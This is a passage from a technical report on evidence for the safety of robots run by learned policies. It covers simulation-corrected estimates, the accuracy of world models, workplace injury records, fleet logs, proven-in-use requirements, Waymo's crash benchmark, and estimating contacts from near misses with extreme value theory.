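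A poor simulator does not bias the estimate as long as the pairs are a random sample of the scenes, but it can make the estimate less precise than real trials alone. The correction helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do. For pass/fail results, the variance of the differences is d − b², where d is the share of pairs that disagree and b is the average difference. In the example, d is 0.07 and b is 0.05, so the variance is 0.0675, compared with 0.12 for the real outcomes.

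### How many real trials it saves

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm. One was a diffusion policy, which generates motions by refining random noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For the extra simulations, they took up to 2,100 more from a public library. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

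Each analysis used 60 pairs and calculated intervals at 90% confidence, with a method that is valid for small samples.

| Policy | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

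To achieve the savings, the team simulated 20 slight variations of each real starting position and averaged the scores, because a single simulated run was a poor predictor of a single real one. For the diffusion policy, each real score was also an average over five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 runs of the real robot.

The last row of the table most resembles a safety case. The real robot almost always succeeded, so its scores hardly varied. The simulated robot failed more often, and its failures did not match the real robot's. The simulations added noise, and the corrected intervals were no better than those from the real trials alone.

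The method also assumes that the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the pairs. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The difference may be due to chance, but if the library objects really were harder, the corrected score would be nearly 5 points too low for the objects the team wanted to test, and adding more pairs would not fix this error.

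### A second test, and a warning about small samples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in MetaFine, a testing framework for precise manipulation. (Their paper is also called *Beyond Binary Success* but is unrelated to the one by Snyder and colleagues.) Xu's team scanned a real workspace with a phone to build the simulation, then had a Franka arm grasp an E-shaped object. For each of two policies, they ran 1,000 simulated grasps, three sets of 20 paired grasps, and 300 real grasps as a reference.

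| Policy | Success in 20 real grasps (three sets) | After correction | Success in 300 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation between sets from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Luck probably explains why these reductions look much better than SureSim's savings, since neither policy meets the condition for the correction to help. With π0.5, simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, which gives the differences a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. With π0, they disagreed in 15 pairs, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.24. At these variances, corrected estimates from sets of 20 should typically vary by about 13 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, so the estimates from three new sets would probably vary much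 more than these did.

The same check would have ruled out the correction for at least one policy in another study. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a low-cost robot arm and on a simulated copy of it. The simulation ranked the policies in the right order but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired runs had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy, and 57 of the 67 disagreements were successes only in simulation. At 56% agreement, the variance of the differences is at least 0.44 − 0.31² ≈ 0.34. The variance of a pass/fail outcome is at most 0.25, so it would be better to use the real trials alone for that policy.

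### Rare hazards still need the real trials

For a rare hazard, the variance of the real outcomes is roughly p, the hazard's probability, and the variance of the differences is roughly d, the share of trials in which simulation and reality disagree. The correction therefore helps only if d is smaller than p. In the glare illustration, the arm swings over the walkway once in 60,000 picks, so a simulator that produced one false swing in 10,000 picks would be too inaccurate to help.

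Suppose that the assessor wants to claim that the probability of a swing is below ε per pick, and that a billion simulated picks have produced no swing. The real arm might still swing with probability ε in scenes where the simulated arm does not. As with event-free trials, ruling this out with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε paired picks without a disagreement, whatever formula combines the data. For ε = 10⁻⁵, that is 300,000 paired picks, or 2,500 hours at 120 picks an hour. Since 300,000 real picks without a swing would support the claim on their own, the simulation does not reduce the number of real picks needed.

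To use fewer real trials, the assessor has to assume something about disagreements that the trials have not shown. The assessor could, for example, assume that simulation and reality disagree only in scenes of a known type. If that type is glossy parcels under glare, which make up one pick in 60, then 5,000 paired picks of such parcels without a disagreement are enough to support the same claim. But this assumption rules out unexpected disagreements in other scenes, and finding those is the main reason for testing a learned policy on a real robot.

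The assessor could also assume that the real hazard rate is at most some multiple of the simulated rate, say 10 times, and estimate that multiple from failures that are common enough to count, such as dropped parcels. This works only if the simulator is about as accurate for swings as it is for drops. A limit on how far the real arm can stray from its simulated path would also help, but it is hard to establish because a slight difference between two images can make a neural network choose a completely different motion.

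Without such an assumption, the correction is better suited to common failures, such as missed grasps, than to the hazardous event itself.

### Learned world models as simulators

Building a realistic physics simulation can take months, so researchers are trying learned world models instead. These are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show next, given its commands. The policy chooses a command based on the predicted images, and the world model then predicts the images that would follow.

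World models' predictions often correlate well with real results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, that world model replayed recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to its images. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), three policies did act inside the world model. The average correlation across four tasks was 0.885, up from 0.602 before the team added supervision of physical states to the model's training.

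A high correlation can still hide large errors in the rates. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for four policies that open and close drawers:

| Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|
| 13.9% | 0.0% |
| 55.6% | 63.0% |
| 58.3% | 79.7% |
| 69.4% | 87.1% |

The predicted and real figures have a correlation of 0.99, but they still differ considerably. The worst policy succeeded in about one in seven generated runs and never on the real robot, while the best had a predicted failure rate of 30.6% and a real one of 12.9%. The real figures come from separate, earlier trials, so there are no pairs of generated and real runs from which to calculate a correction.

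Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on which policies researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp, a flaw that favours bad policies.

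World models also tend to miss the point at which a policy stops working. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional simulator as the reference and found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. They then tested seven world models on these pairs, and 95% of the predicted changes were too small. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

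Zhang and colleagues also compared six world models with 400 runs of a real G1 humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes. On average, the models' estimates of how often the robot would choose the wrong action, or carry out the right one badly, were off by 9 to 24 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the test of small scene changes on the real robot.

### Checking safety violations as well as success

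Studies of world models mostly check whether the robot completed its task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also looked for unsafe behavior. They compared predictions for eight versions of a policy with more than 1,600 real trials, and used an image editor to add hazards and people to the scenes. In one generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. The team recreated some of these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The world model is therefore useful for finding hazards, but the team did not compare predicted and real violation rates. The videos also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

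Physics simulators have had more direct tests. *OopsieVerse* (2026) trained policies in simulation to shelve a cereal box and pour water, with and without information about damage, and then tried them on a real arm. With that information, unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% to 15% of 20 trials. Training on simulated damage therefore seems to make the real robot safer, but this result does not show that the simulated damage rate matches the real one.

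In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for 200 household tasks, covering spills, collisions and steps done in the wrong order, and used software to check every simulated run against them. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule. They also applied the rules to a real Franka arm and found that simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for violations.

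Task success carried over even though the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. The correlation of 0.09 for violation rates does not prove that the simulated rates were far off, because a correlation can also be low when the rates hardly differ between the cases compared. It does give an assessor good reason not to apply a multiplier estimated from failed tasks to hazardous events. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that a robot on real hardware may still succeed at putting objects in the right place while pressing harder than its force limit allows.

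## Reading accident records and fleet logs

Evidence from robots already at work comes from injury records kept by employers and insurers, and from the robots' own logs. The injury records help an assessor find hazards, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a learned policy will cause a hazardous event, even though they go back decades and cover a great many machines.

### What the injury records count

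American employers must report severe work injuries, including hospital admissions and amputations, to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. In 54 of these accidents the robot was stationary, and most of the 66 people's injuries they caused were amputated fingers or broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

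A separate national census records workplace deaths, but it has no code for robots. For the NIOSH study *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the census's descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read every match. He confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. His rules would include a worker whom a robot arm knocked into another machine, and one who fell from a height while servicing a robot.

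The largest and newest collection is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 insurance claims that matched the team's keywords, and the team kept 1,076. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in South Korea that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

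| Source | Place and period | What it counts | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims of any severity | 1,076 | 54 |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 | 34 |

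The Ohio claims data alone contain more than five times as many cases a year as the national severe-injury data, probably mainly because they include less severe injuries. Of the Ohio claims, 85% involved at most a week off work, and only 159, or eight a year, involved a longer absence.

### Why the counts give no rate for a policy

None of these sources records how long the robots ran. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate injuries per worker, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. OSHA publishes severe-injury rates per 100,000 full-time workers in an industry, but most of those workers may never go near a robot. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) gives a count of robots from the industry's international federation, but not the hours they run.

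Trends are also hard to interpret without data on hours. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be part of the reason. That is plausible, especially since robots became more common over the period, but nobody can say how much the risk per hour fell.

The records also rarely describe how the robot was controlled. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online register of accidents, describes a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. He watched two complete cycles, then stepped towards one of the robots during the third, and it came down on his head. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot left its programmed path. The accident happened because a person was inside the cell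 with the power on, so it is evidence about access and exposure and does not help estimate how often a neural network would choose a wrong motion.

Many "robot-related" cases do not involve a robot's motion. In Ohio, 222 claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and in at least 202 claims the robot had no power. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes.

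Other injuries never reach the records. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of how roboticists describe hazardous work, cites estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. If 70% of robot injuries were missed, the true number would be about 3.3 times the recorded one. Severe injuries are harder to overlook than minor ones, so the same correction would not suit every source. The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably own many of the robots. Layne thinks his keywords missed some deaths too, and suggests that searching for "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) might have found more.

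The age of the old records is a better reason for caution than the common objection that they describe caged robots. The deaths end in 2017 and the Ohio claims in 2020, before vision-language-action models reached factories. The objection about cages is roughly right for the deaths, most of which appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, but the claims are more mixed. Reviewers could tell whether there was a cage in only 486 cases, and 336 of those had none.

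Suppose someone calculates a rate anyway. As an illustration, let 300,000 American robots each run 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 1.2 billion hours. The 9.6 severe accidents a year then give

9.6 / 1,200,000,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

which is better than PL d requires of a safety function. But this is the rate of severe injuries that remain after fences, stops, empty aisles and people jumping out of the way. An assessor cannot use it as the probability of a hazardous event.

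### What the records are good for

Accident descriptions can show an assessor which events to define. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A definition based on the distance between a robot's arm and a person would not cover this event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with company filings, found no mention of such a harm in Amazon's annual reports before or after the accident. The accident record does not identify the robot's maker or control software.

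The death records also show when people enter the robot's space. Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of Layne's 41 cases. Seventeen of the descriptions give the type of work, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A learned policy that jams more often than the program it replaces will bring people into the cell more often, even if every jam is harmless, so the assessor should count recoveries when estimating exposure.

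Humanoids have no comparable accident history yet. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) collected 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Two people labelled the warning signs in each event and agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). Their labels help identify what tends to precede a fall or a collision. But people choose which videos to post, and nobody knows how many uneventful hours of operation there were for each video posted.

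### What a fleet log needs

A fleet log can supply the missing hours. At a minimum it should contain four things:

- **Hours:** time with the policy in control and work to do, separately for each robot, site and policy version, and with a separate total for time with a person in reach.
- **Interventions:** every time a person takes over, stops the robot or corrects its work, with the reason.
- **Protective stops:** every time a safety function acts, with enough sensor data to tell a worker walking past from an arm going the wrong way.
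- **Contacts:** every touch between the robot and a person, with the estimated force and the smallest force the sensors can detect.

Interventions need the most care, because a good operator prevents the events that the assessor wants to count. For example, suppose 20 robots are switched on for a total of 3,200 hours in a month, but the policy controls them for only 2,400 of those hours. An arm swings into a walkway three times, and operators stop another 12 swings that were heading there. A developer who divides the three completed crossings by all 3,200 hours gets 0.0009 events per hour. Including the 12 interrupted swings and dividing by only the hours under policy control gives 15/2,400 = 0.006 events per hour, nearly seven times as much, with an upper 95% bound of 0.0096.

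Some of the interrupted arms might have stopped by themselves. Replaying those moments in simulation could show how many would have, but until someone does that, it is safer to count them all.

Logs can also omit the worst events. If a humanoid falls and breaks its computer, the last few seconds of data may never reach the server. The assessor can check for this by comparing the log with repair orders, first-aid books and the robot's hour meter. The assessor should also find out why any robot disappears from the log mid-shift.

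### What developers have published

Kim and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of learned controllers on a working production line. Their robot ran for 5 hours 10 minutes at Neuromeka's factory, assembling and soldering cables on 108 motors at an average of 159 seconds per motor, excluding interruptions. A worker came to load or remove material about every 12 to 15 minutes, or 21 to 26 times during the run. A neural network monitored the surroundings through a laser scanner, slowed the robot to 70% of its speed when someone came near, and stopped it when they entered the working area.

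The article describes these slowdowns and stops as repeated but gives no total in its results. At 159 seconds each, 108 motors take 286 minutes, so interruptions of all kinds used about 24 of the 310 minutes. That time doesn't measure how safe the monitor is. Even if the monitor responded correctly on all of, say, 23 visits, the chance that it misses a visitor could still be as high as 12%. The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification.

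Operators had to repair two badly inserted cables, which took about 47 seconds each. In both cases the robot's software had marked the insertion as successful too early, and people found the fault later during quality checks. A log built only from the software's labels would have recorded two successes. A log could miss hazards in the same way if it relies on the policy, or a model trained on the same images, to label them.

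Reports on much longer deployments give less detail. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had worked for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The company named zero interventions per shift as a goal but did not publish counts of protective stops or contacts with people. If no hazardous events had occurred in those hours, they would support an upper bound of 0.0024 per hour, but we can't calculate any bound without a count of those events.

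Agility Robotics announced in the same month that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. This figure counts cycles. Like Google DeepMind's 96% at Mercedes-Benz, it was reported without the number of cycles per hour, which is needed to calculate an hourly rate.

Few accident records and fleet logs are available, which is perhaps unsurprising. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made the individual judgements, and experts checked a sample. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. A company whose robot still falls that far short has little reason to publish its stops and contacts, because the public would compare it with competitors that publish nothing.

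### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows a designer to justify a component as "proven in use", based on its operating history instead of how its developers built it. This option matters for the policy that moves a robot mainly if the policy is part of a safety function, as a humanoid's balancing policy is. It would also matter for a learned safety monitor like Neuromeka's.

The 2010 edition requires the component to have a restricted and clearly specified function. Its past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones, or close enough, and the designer must analyse any differences. The history must show statistically that dangerous failures are rare enough for the safety level claimed, and hours count only if somebody would have noticed and reported a failure. Part 7 of the standard, a guide to techniques, adds minimum criteria for field experience: an unchanged specification, ten systems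 in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and one year of service.

For 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the event-free formula gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the upper limit of PL d. Figure's 1,250 hours are 1.25% of that 100,000-hour minimum.

A large fleet can collect the hours, but keeping the software unchanged while it does so is hard. Suppose a developer has 100 robots on single shifts and updates the policy every month. Each version gets about 16,700 hours, so none reaches 100,000. With 600 robots, a version would reach 100,000 hours in a month, but its record would still cover only that month rather than a full year.

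With conventional software, an engineer may be able to show that a change to the user interface cannot affect the stop function, so hours logged before the change still count towards the stop function's record. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters. Fixing its behaviour with glossy parcels may alter how it handles matt ones, and engineers cannot tell whether it has by reading the parameters. Developers can keep their logged hours valid by freezing the version used near people and testing updates elsewhere, but a known fault then stays in service longer.

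Showing that conditions are similar is at least as hard. A pressure sensor has a short list of relevant conditions (temperature, vibration, fluid and supply voltage), but a vision policy's conditions include everything its cameras can see. The requirement for a restricted function also rules out much of what makes these policies attractive. A policy that only places brackets in a fixed container might qualify one day, but one that follows any spoken instruction cannot.

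### How driverless cars got a comparison

Driverless cars have the fullest field data of any learned system operating around the public. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If we assume an average speed of 15 miles an hour, that is about 18 million hours of driving, some 14,000 times the hours Figure reported at BMW.

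The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for deaths. Injury crashes are common enough for Waymo to measure their rate directly.

The 82% depends on the human figure as much as on Waymo's. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described how to build such a benchmark in a 2024 paper:

1. Take crashes from police records for the areas where the driverless cars operate, and keep only ordinary passenger vehicles on the types of road those cars use.
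2. Divide by official estimates of how far such vehicles drive on those roads.
3. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars collide, both count, because Waymo also counts every crash that one of its cars is in.
4. Correct for crashes that the police never hear about. The federal road safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

Later work by Waymo also corrects for where in a city its cars drive, because they spend more time than the average driver in dense districts where crashes are more common.

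These choices change the result noticeably. If the 82% includes the full correction for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 74% without it. Chance now matters much less. If, for example, comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over the same distance, compared with 194 for Waymo's cars. Random variation in the 194 would move the 82% by only two or three percentage points either way.

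Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for some caution, although outsiders can check much of it against public crash reports. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. The 270 million miles also cover many versions of the software, so the 82% describes the fleet's past performance well but is weaker evidence about the current version. It would not meet the proven-in-use requirement for unchanged software.

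### Why robot fleets cannot do the same yet

Waymo's comparison relies on a federal order that, since 2021, has required companies operating driverless cars to report their crashes, including many without serious injuries. A warehouse owner has to tell OSHA if a robot amputates someone's finger, but not if it bruises a shoulder or swings across an empty walkway. OSHA reports also have no standard field for how the robot was controlled. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number, but for a learned policy the report would also need the software version. Layne noted in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would at least make the keyword searches unnecessary.

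Robots also have no common measure of exposure. A mile is similar exposure for a Waymo car and a human driver on the same street, but an hour of robot operation could mean 120 picks beside a busy walkway or one pallet move in a locked hall. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct numerical comparison remained limited after three years of evaluations, even among three robots, which cleaned a park, cleaned an underpass and helped visitors in a library. It recommends a shared procedure for choosing measures instead of one fixed set. For arms and humanoids at work, hours with a person within reach would probably be the best common unit.

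Finally, robot accident rates lack a human baseline. Neuromeka's soldering station used to be a manual job, so the fair comparison is with the burns and strains of the people who did it. One station's history is too short to provide that comparison, because at an illustrative rate of three injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, a single worker would average one injury about every 33 years. Insurers such as Ohio's have enough claims to build baselines for common tasks, but they would also need employers to report the hours people spend on each task.

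## Using near misses to estimate injuries

A workstation with one worker can go decades between injuries, so an assessor can learn little about its robot by counting them. Near misses are far more common. If the arm comes within 10 cm of someone 0.2 times an hour (an illustrative figure), a workstation on a single shift has eight such approaches a week and 400 a year. An assessor who knew the ratio of approaches to injuries could estimate the injury rate within weeks. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for robots, and attempts to find a universal ratio have had little success.

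### What a robot's log could count

| Near miss | What the log records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Close approach | The smallest gap between robot and person in each encounter | A slow arm 5 cm away may be harmless |
| Short time to contact | The gap divided by the closing speed, at its lowest | Assumes that both keep moving as they are |
| Protective stop | Each time a safety function halts the robot | Often only a person walking past |
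| Light contact | Each touch with a force below the injury limit | Ignores burns and cuts, which depend on the tool |
| Human take-over | Each time an operator stops or corrects the robot | Depends on how cautious the operator is |

Time to contact is distance divided by closing speed. An arm 20 cm from a hand and closing at 1 m/s is 0.2 seconds from contact, while one closing at 10 cm/s is two seconds away. Protective stops are the easiest to count, but they need the most sorting to find the ones that prevented a collision. In the earlier parcel arm example, only one stop in 12 did.

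### Heinrich's ratio

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents from insurance data. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents in which nobody was hurt. Safety managers have used this 300:29:1 triangle ever since. Nobody can check the ratios because his original data are not available.

A fixed ratio is only meaningful with a fixed definition of a near miss. For the arm above, the ratio predicts 1.3 major injuries a year from 400 approaches. Suppose one approach in 12 comes within 5 cm. If the assessor had counted only those, the count would be 33 a year and the prediction would be 0.11 major injuries for the same robot.

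Mining records have the same problem. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covers 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. The mines reported about 149,000 non-fatal injuries but only 22,140 incidents without injury, the reverse of Heinrich's proportions. This is probably because mines have to report only certain kinds of incident when no one is hurt, such as roof falls and fires.

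Yorio and Moore also tested whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. After they allowed for hours worked and other incidents, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%. Each additional incident without injury raised them by 2%, and less serious injuries made no clear difference. Near misses therefore helped only slightly in predicting deaths.

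Trends in construction are further evidence against a fixed ratio. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) shows that the rate of non-fatal injuries in American construction fell sharply between 2010 and 2021, while the death rate levelled off. If the ratio were constant, the two rates would have fallen together.

### Two conditions for a useful near miss

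Near misses can be used to estimate injuries only if both arise in the same way, so that a slightly worse near miss would have hurt someone. The number of near misses per injury must also be stable across sites and over time, and this must have been checked against real injuries.

The construction study tested whether minor and serious injuries have the same causes. A panel of safety experts reviewed 38 incidents without knowing how they had ended, and checked each for seven possible causes. Two causes were much more common in the 13 serious injuries than in the 13 minor ones. A direct safeguard, such as a barrier that works even if someone makes a mistake, was missing or inadequate in all the serious cases and 8% of the minor ones. The work plan was missing, inadequate or not followed in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones.

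The other 12 incidents were near misses that could have caused serious injury, and the panel found no significant differences between these and the serious injuries. This gives some support for using near misses to estimate injuries, but the support is limited. The study defined such a near miss as exposure to more than 1,500 joules of energy without a direct safeguard, so these incidents were bound to match the serious injuries in lacking a safeguard. Twelve cases are also too few to rule out large differences in the other causes.

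The energy threshold would not suit robots either. An arm with an effective moving mass of 20 kg has only 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, yet *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* reports that the severe injuries from stationary robots were mainly finger amputations and fractures. An arm can keep pushing after contact, so its kinetic energy is a poor guide to how badly it can crush a finger.

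Other research has found that minor and severe accidents do share causes, particularly when they involve the same type of hazard. It is therefore better to count near misses separately for each hazard. Dropped parcels may help predict foot injuries, but there is little reason to expect them to predict how often the arm traps a hand.

A log that counts near misses only in automatic operation would leave out those that happen during teaching, testing and maintenance. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) cites a Japanese finding that most robot accidents happened during these tasks. It also describes a welding cell whose operators cleaned the tip of the welding tool, close to the arm, about 30 times a day.

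### Extrapolating from close approaches to contact

Traffic engineers have a way to avoid assuming a fixed ratio. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, estimated how often cars collide at right angles from how narrowly they miss each other. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. For an arm working near people, the method has four steps:

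1. Record the closest approach in each encounter. If an arm hovers near someone for a minute, that is one encounter.
2. Choose a threshold distance u, and keep only the approaches that come closer than u.
3. For each of these, calculate how far past the threshold the arm came, y = u − distance, and fit a curve to the values.
4. Extend the curve to y = u, where the distance is zero and the arm touches the person.

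The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the tails of many distributions if the threshold is extreme enough. With this curve, the share of approaches that end in contact is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly closer approaches become rarer, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline slows down (ξ above 0) or speeds up (ξ below 0). If ξ is 0, the tail is exponential and the share is e^(−u/σ).

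Suppose, as an illustration, that approaches within 10 cm occur 0.2 times an hour.

| Scale σ | Shape ξ | Share of approaches that end in contact | Contacts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | 0 | 0.13% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.0 cm | 0 | 0.67% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1.5 cm | 0.1 | 0.60% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1.5 cm | −0.1 | 0.0017% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 cm | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

In 1,000 hours, about six months of data on a single shift, the cell would have 200 approaches. If the tail is exponential and their average distance past the threshold is 1.75 cm, the 95% interval for the scale runs from about 1.5 to 2.0 cm. The injury estimate still varies fivefold across that interval.

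The shape parameter ξ affects the estimated contact rate even more. Raising ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 increases the rate more than 350-fold, and an estimate of ξ = 0 from 200 approaches would be compatible with either value. At ξ = −0.15, the fitted tail ends exactly at the person's skin, so the estimated contact rate is zero.

The method can still seem far better than counting contacts. After 1,000 hours without a contact, counting gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻³ contacts per hour. With an exponential tail, the bound is about 1.2 × 10⁻³ if the estimated scale is 1.75 cm, and about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ if it is 1.0 cm, which is over 100 times lower than the bound from counting.

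But with a scale of 1.0 cm, the closest of the 200 approaches would typically still be about 4 cm away. The assessor would have no data on those last 4 cm and would have to assume that the tail stays exponential. The method relies most on this unchecked assumption in the cases where it saves the most time.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption as a requirement that the process be smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) similarly assumes that collisions are at the extreme end of the same spectrum as conflicts. The assumption is plausible for an arm that drifts slightly off course, but not for the glare failure, because thousands of ordinary approaches would contain no sign of the swing.

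### How well the method predicts crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested their method at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They filmed each for eight hours and measured the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and another reaching it. The predicted number of crashes fell within the 95% interval calculated from crash records at seven of the 12 junctions. The estimates were very uncertain. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates as precise as those from four years of crash records.

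Measuring near misses accurately was difficult. Songchitruksa and Tarko's full report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, reports that neither of two automatic video systems was accurate enough, so they measured the times frame by frame. A robot knows its own position from its joint sensors, but it has to estimate the person's position from a camera or scanner. An error of a few centimetres would matter a lot when the threshold is 10 cm.

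A more recent test shows that such comparisons can be lenient. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with a driving model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They fitted tail distributions to the simulated times to collision and compared the resulting crash predictions with three years of police-reported crashes. The predictions for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals when they fitted each of five simulated hours separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the hours before fitting.

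However, the intervals were wide, running from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year at two of the junctions. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have scored five out of five. A guess of one crash a year, chosen with hindsight, would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly smaller than the 0.61 and 0.56 that Liu and colleagues report for their two approaches. The study therefore shows that the predictions were of the right order of magnitude, but not that they can be used to distinguish safe junctions from dangerous ones.

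One of the pooled fits also had the problem described in the last row of the table above. The fitted tail ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so the predicted crash rate was zero, although the police had recorded two crashes there in three years.

Two other results from Leeds matter for generating near misses in a robot simulator. A conventional rule-based driving model with its default settings produced times to collision that clustered around several separate values, and the fits to them were either invalid or predicted no crashes. The learned model produced some crashes directly, but counting them gave estimates of 1,752 a year at one junction, 47,304 at another and none at the other three. Its near misses were much more realistic than its crashes, probably because its training data contained few or no crashes.

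Researchers still disagree about how to apply the method. *A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* found that a threshold that varies with conditions gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one at four Canadian junctions. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) reviewed two decades of work and listed the choice of near-miss measure and sample size as open problems.

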